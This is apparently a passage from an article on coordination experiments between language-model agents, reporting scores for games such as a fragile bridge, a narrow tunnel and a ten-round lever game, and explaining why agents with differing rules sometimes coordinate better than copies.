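| Fragile bridge | Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.7 | −15.9 | 14% | 30% |
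| Fragile bridge | GPT-5.2 | −13.0 | −13.7 | 10% | 10% |
| Narrow tunnel | Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.6 | −5.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Narrow tunnel | GPT-5.2 | −8.9 | −8.4 | 2% | 2% |

In Cat & Dog, the rule led both models to remove the wall every time. It also worked between different models. In a small test of four models, some newer and some older, every pair scored 5 in every game. Worked examples of good coordination in other games were much less reliable.

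In the repeated game, the same caution reduced Grok's and GPT-5.2's scores by 40% to 48%. After one or two rounds, players can use what has happened to agree on a code, as Crawford and Haller's players do with a lucky match. With the rule, the models gave up points for the safe option in all ten rounds.

The bridge results show why the rule is poorly suited to dividing roles. Grok's agents stopped breaking the bridge, which greatly improved their average score, but they failed twice as often because each waited for the other to go first. As in the DivvyBench tests in *Theory of Scene*, the rule excludes any fixed assignment of leader and follower, and it doesn't provide a random draw or a real difference between the agents to replace it.

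Hayler and colleagues also had a language model revise the principles repeatedly, keeping versions that improved cross-play between programs in Cat & Dog and on the bridge. The resulting rule is to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. It is about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten rule and gave Grok higher scores overall. It neither explicitly bans reversible roles nor gives agents a way to choose one.

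### When different rules work better together

Agents trained or programmed apart sometimes have an advantage over copies, because their rules can differ in a useful way. In the ten-round game with five differently numbered levers, for example, a player using Claude's rule starts at lever 1 and follows the other player only to a higher-numbered lever. One of DeepSeek's programs also starts at lever 1, but after every miss it moves to the lever the other player just pulled.

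Call the first player's lever 1 P and the second player's lever 1 Q. If these are different levers, the players move as follows:

| Round | Claude and Claude | DeepSeek and DeepSeek | Claude and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P, Q | P, Q | P, Q |
| 2 | Q, P | Q, P | Q, P |
| 3 | Q, P | P, Q | Q, Q |
| 4 | Q, P | Q, P | Q, Q |

Two players using Claude's rule swap levers once and then stay mismatched, while two using DeepSeek's rule swap forever. If one player uses Claude's rule and the other uses DeepSeek's, they swap once, then the Claude player stays while the DeepSeek player switches to the same lever, and they match from the third round on.

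Two players with the same rule score only if P and Q happen to be the same lever. The chance of this is one in five, so they average 2 points out of 10, while the mixed pair averages 8.4. In the experiment, Claude's programs averaged 2.3 with themselves and 6.2 with other models' programs. Across all five models, the average was 4.6 in self-play and 5.5 in cross-play.
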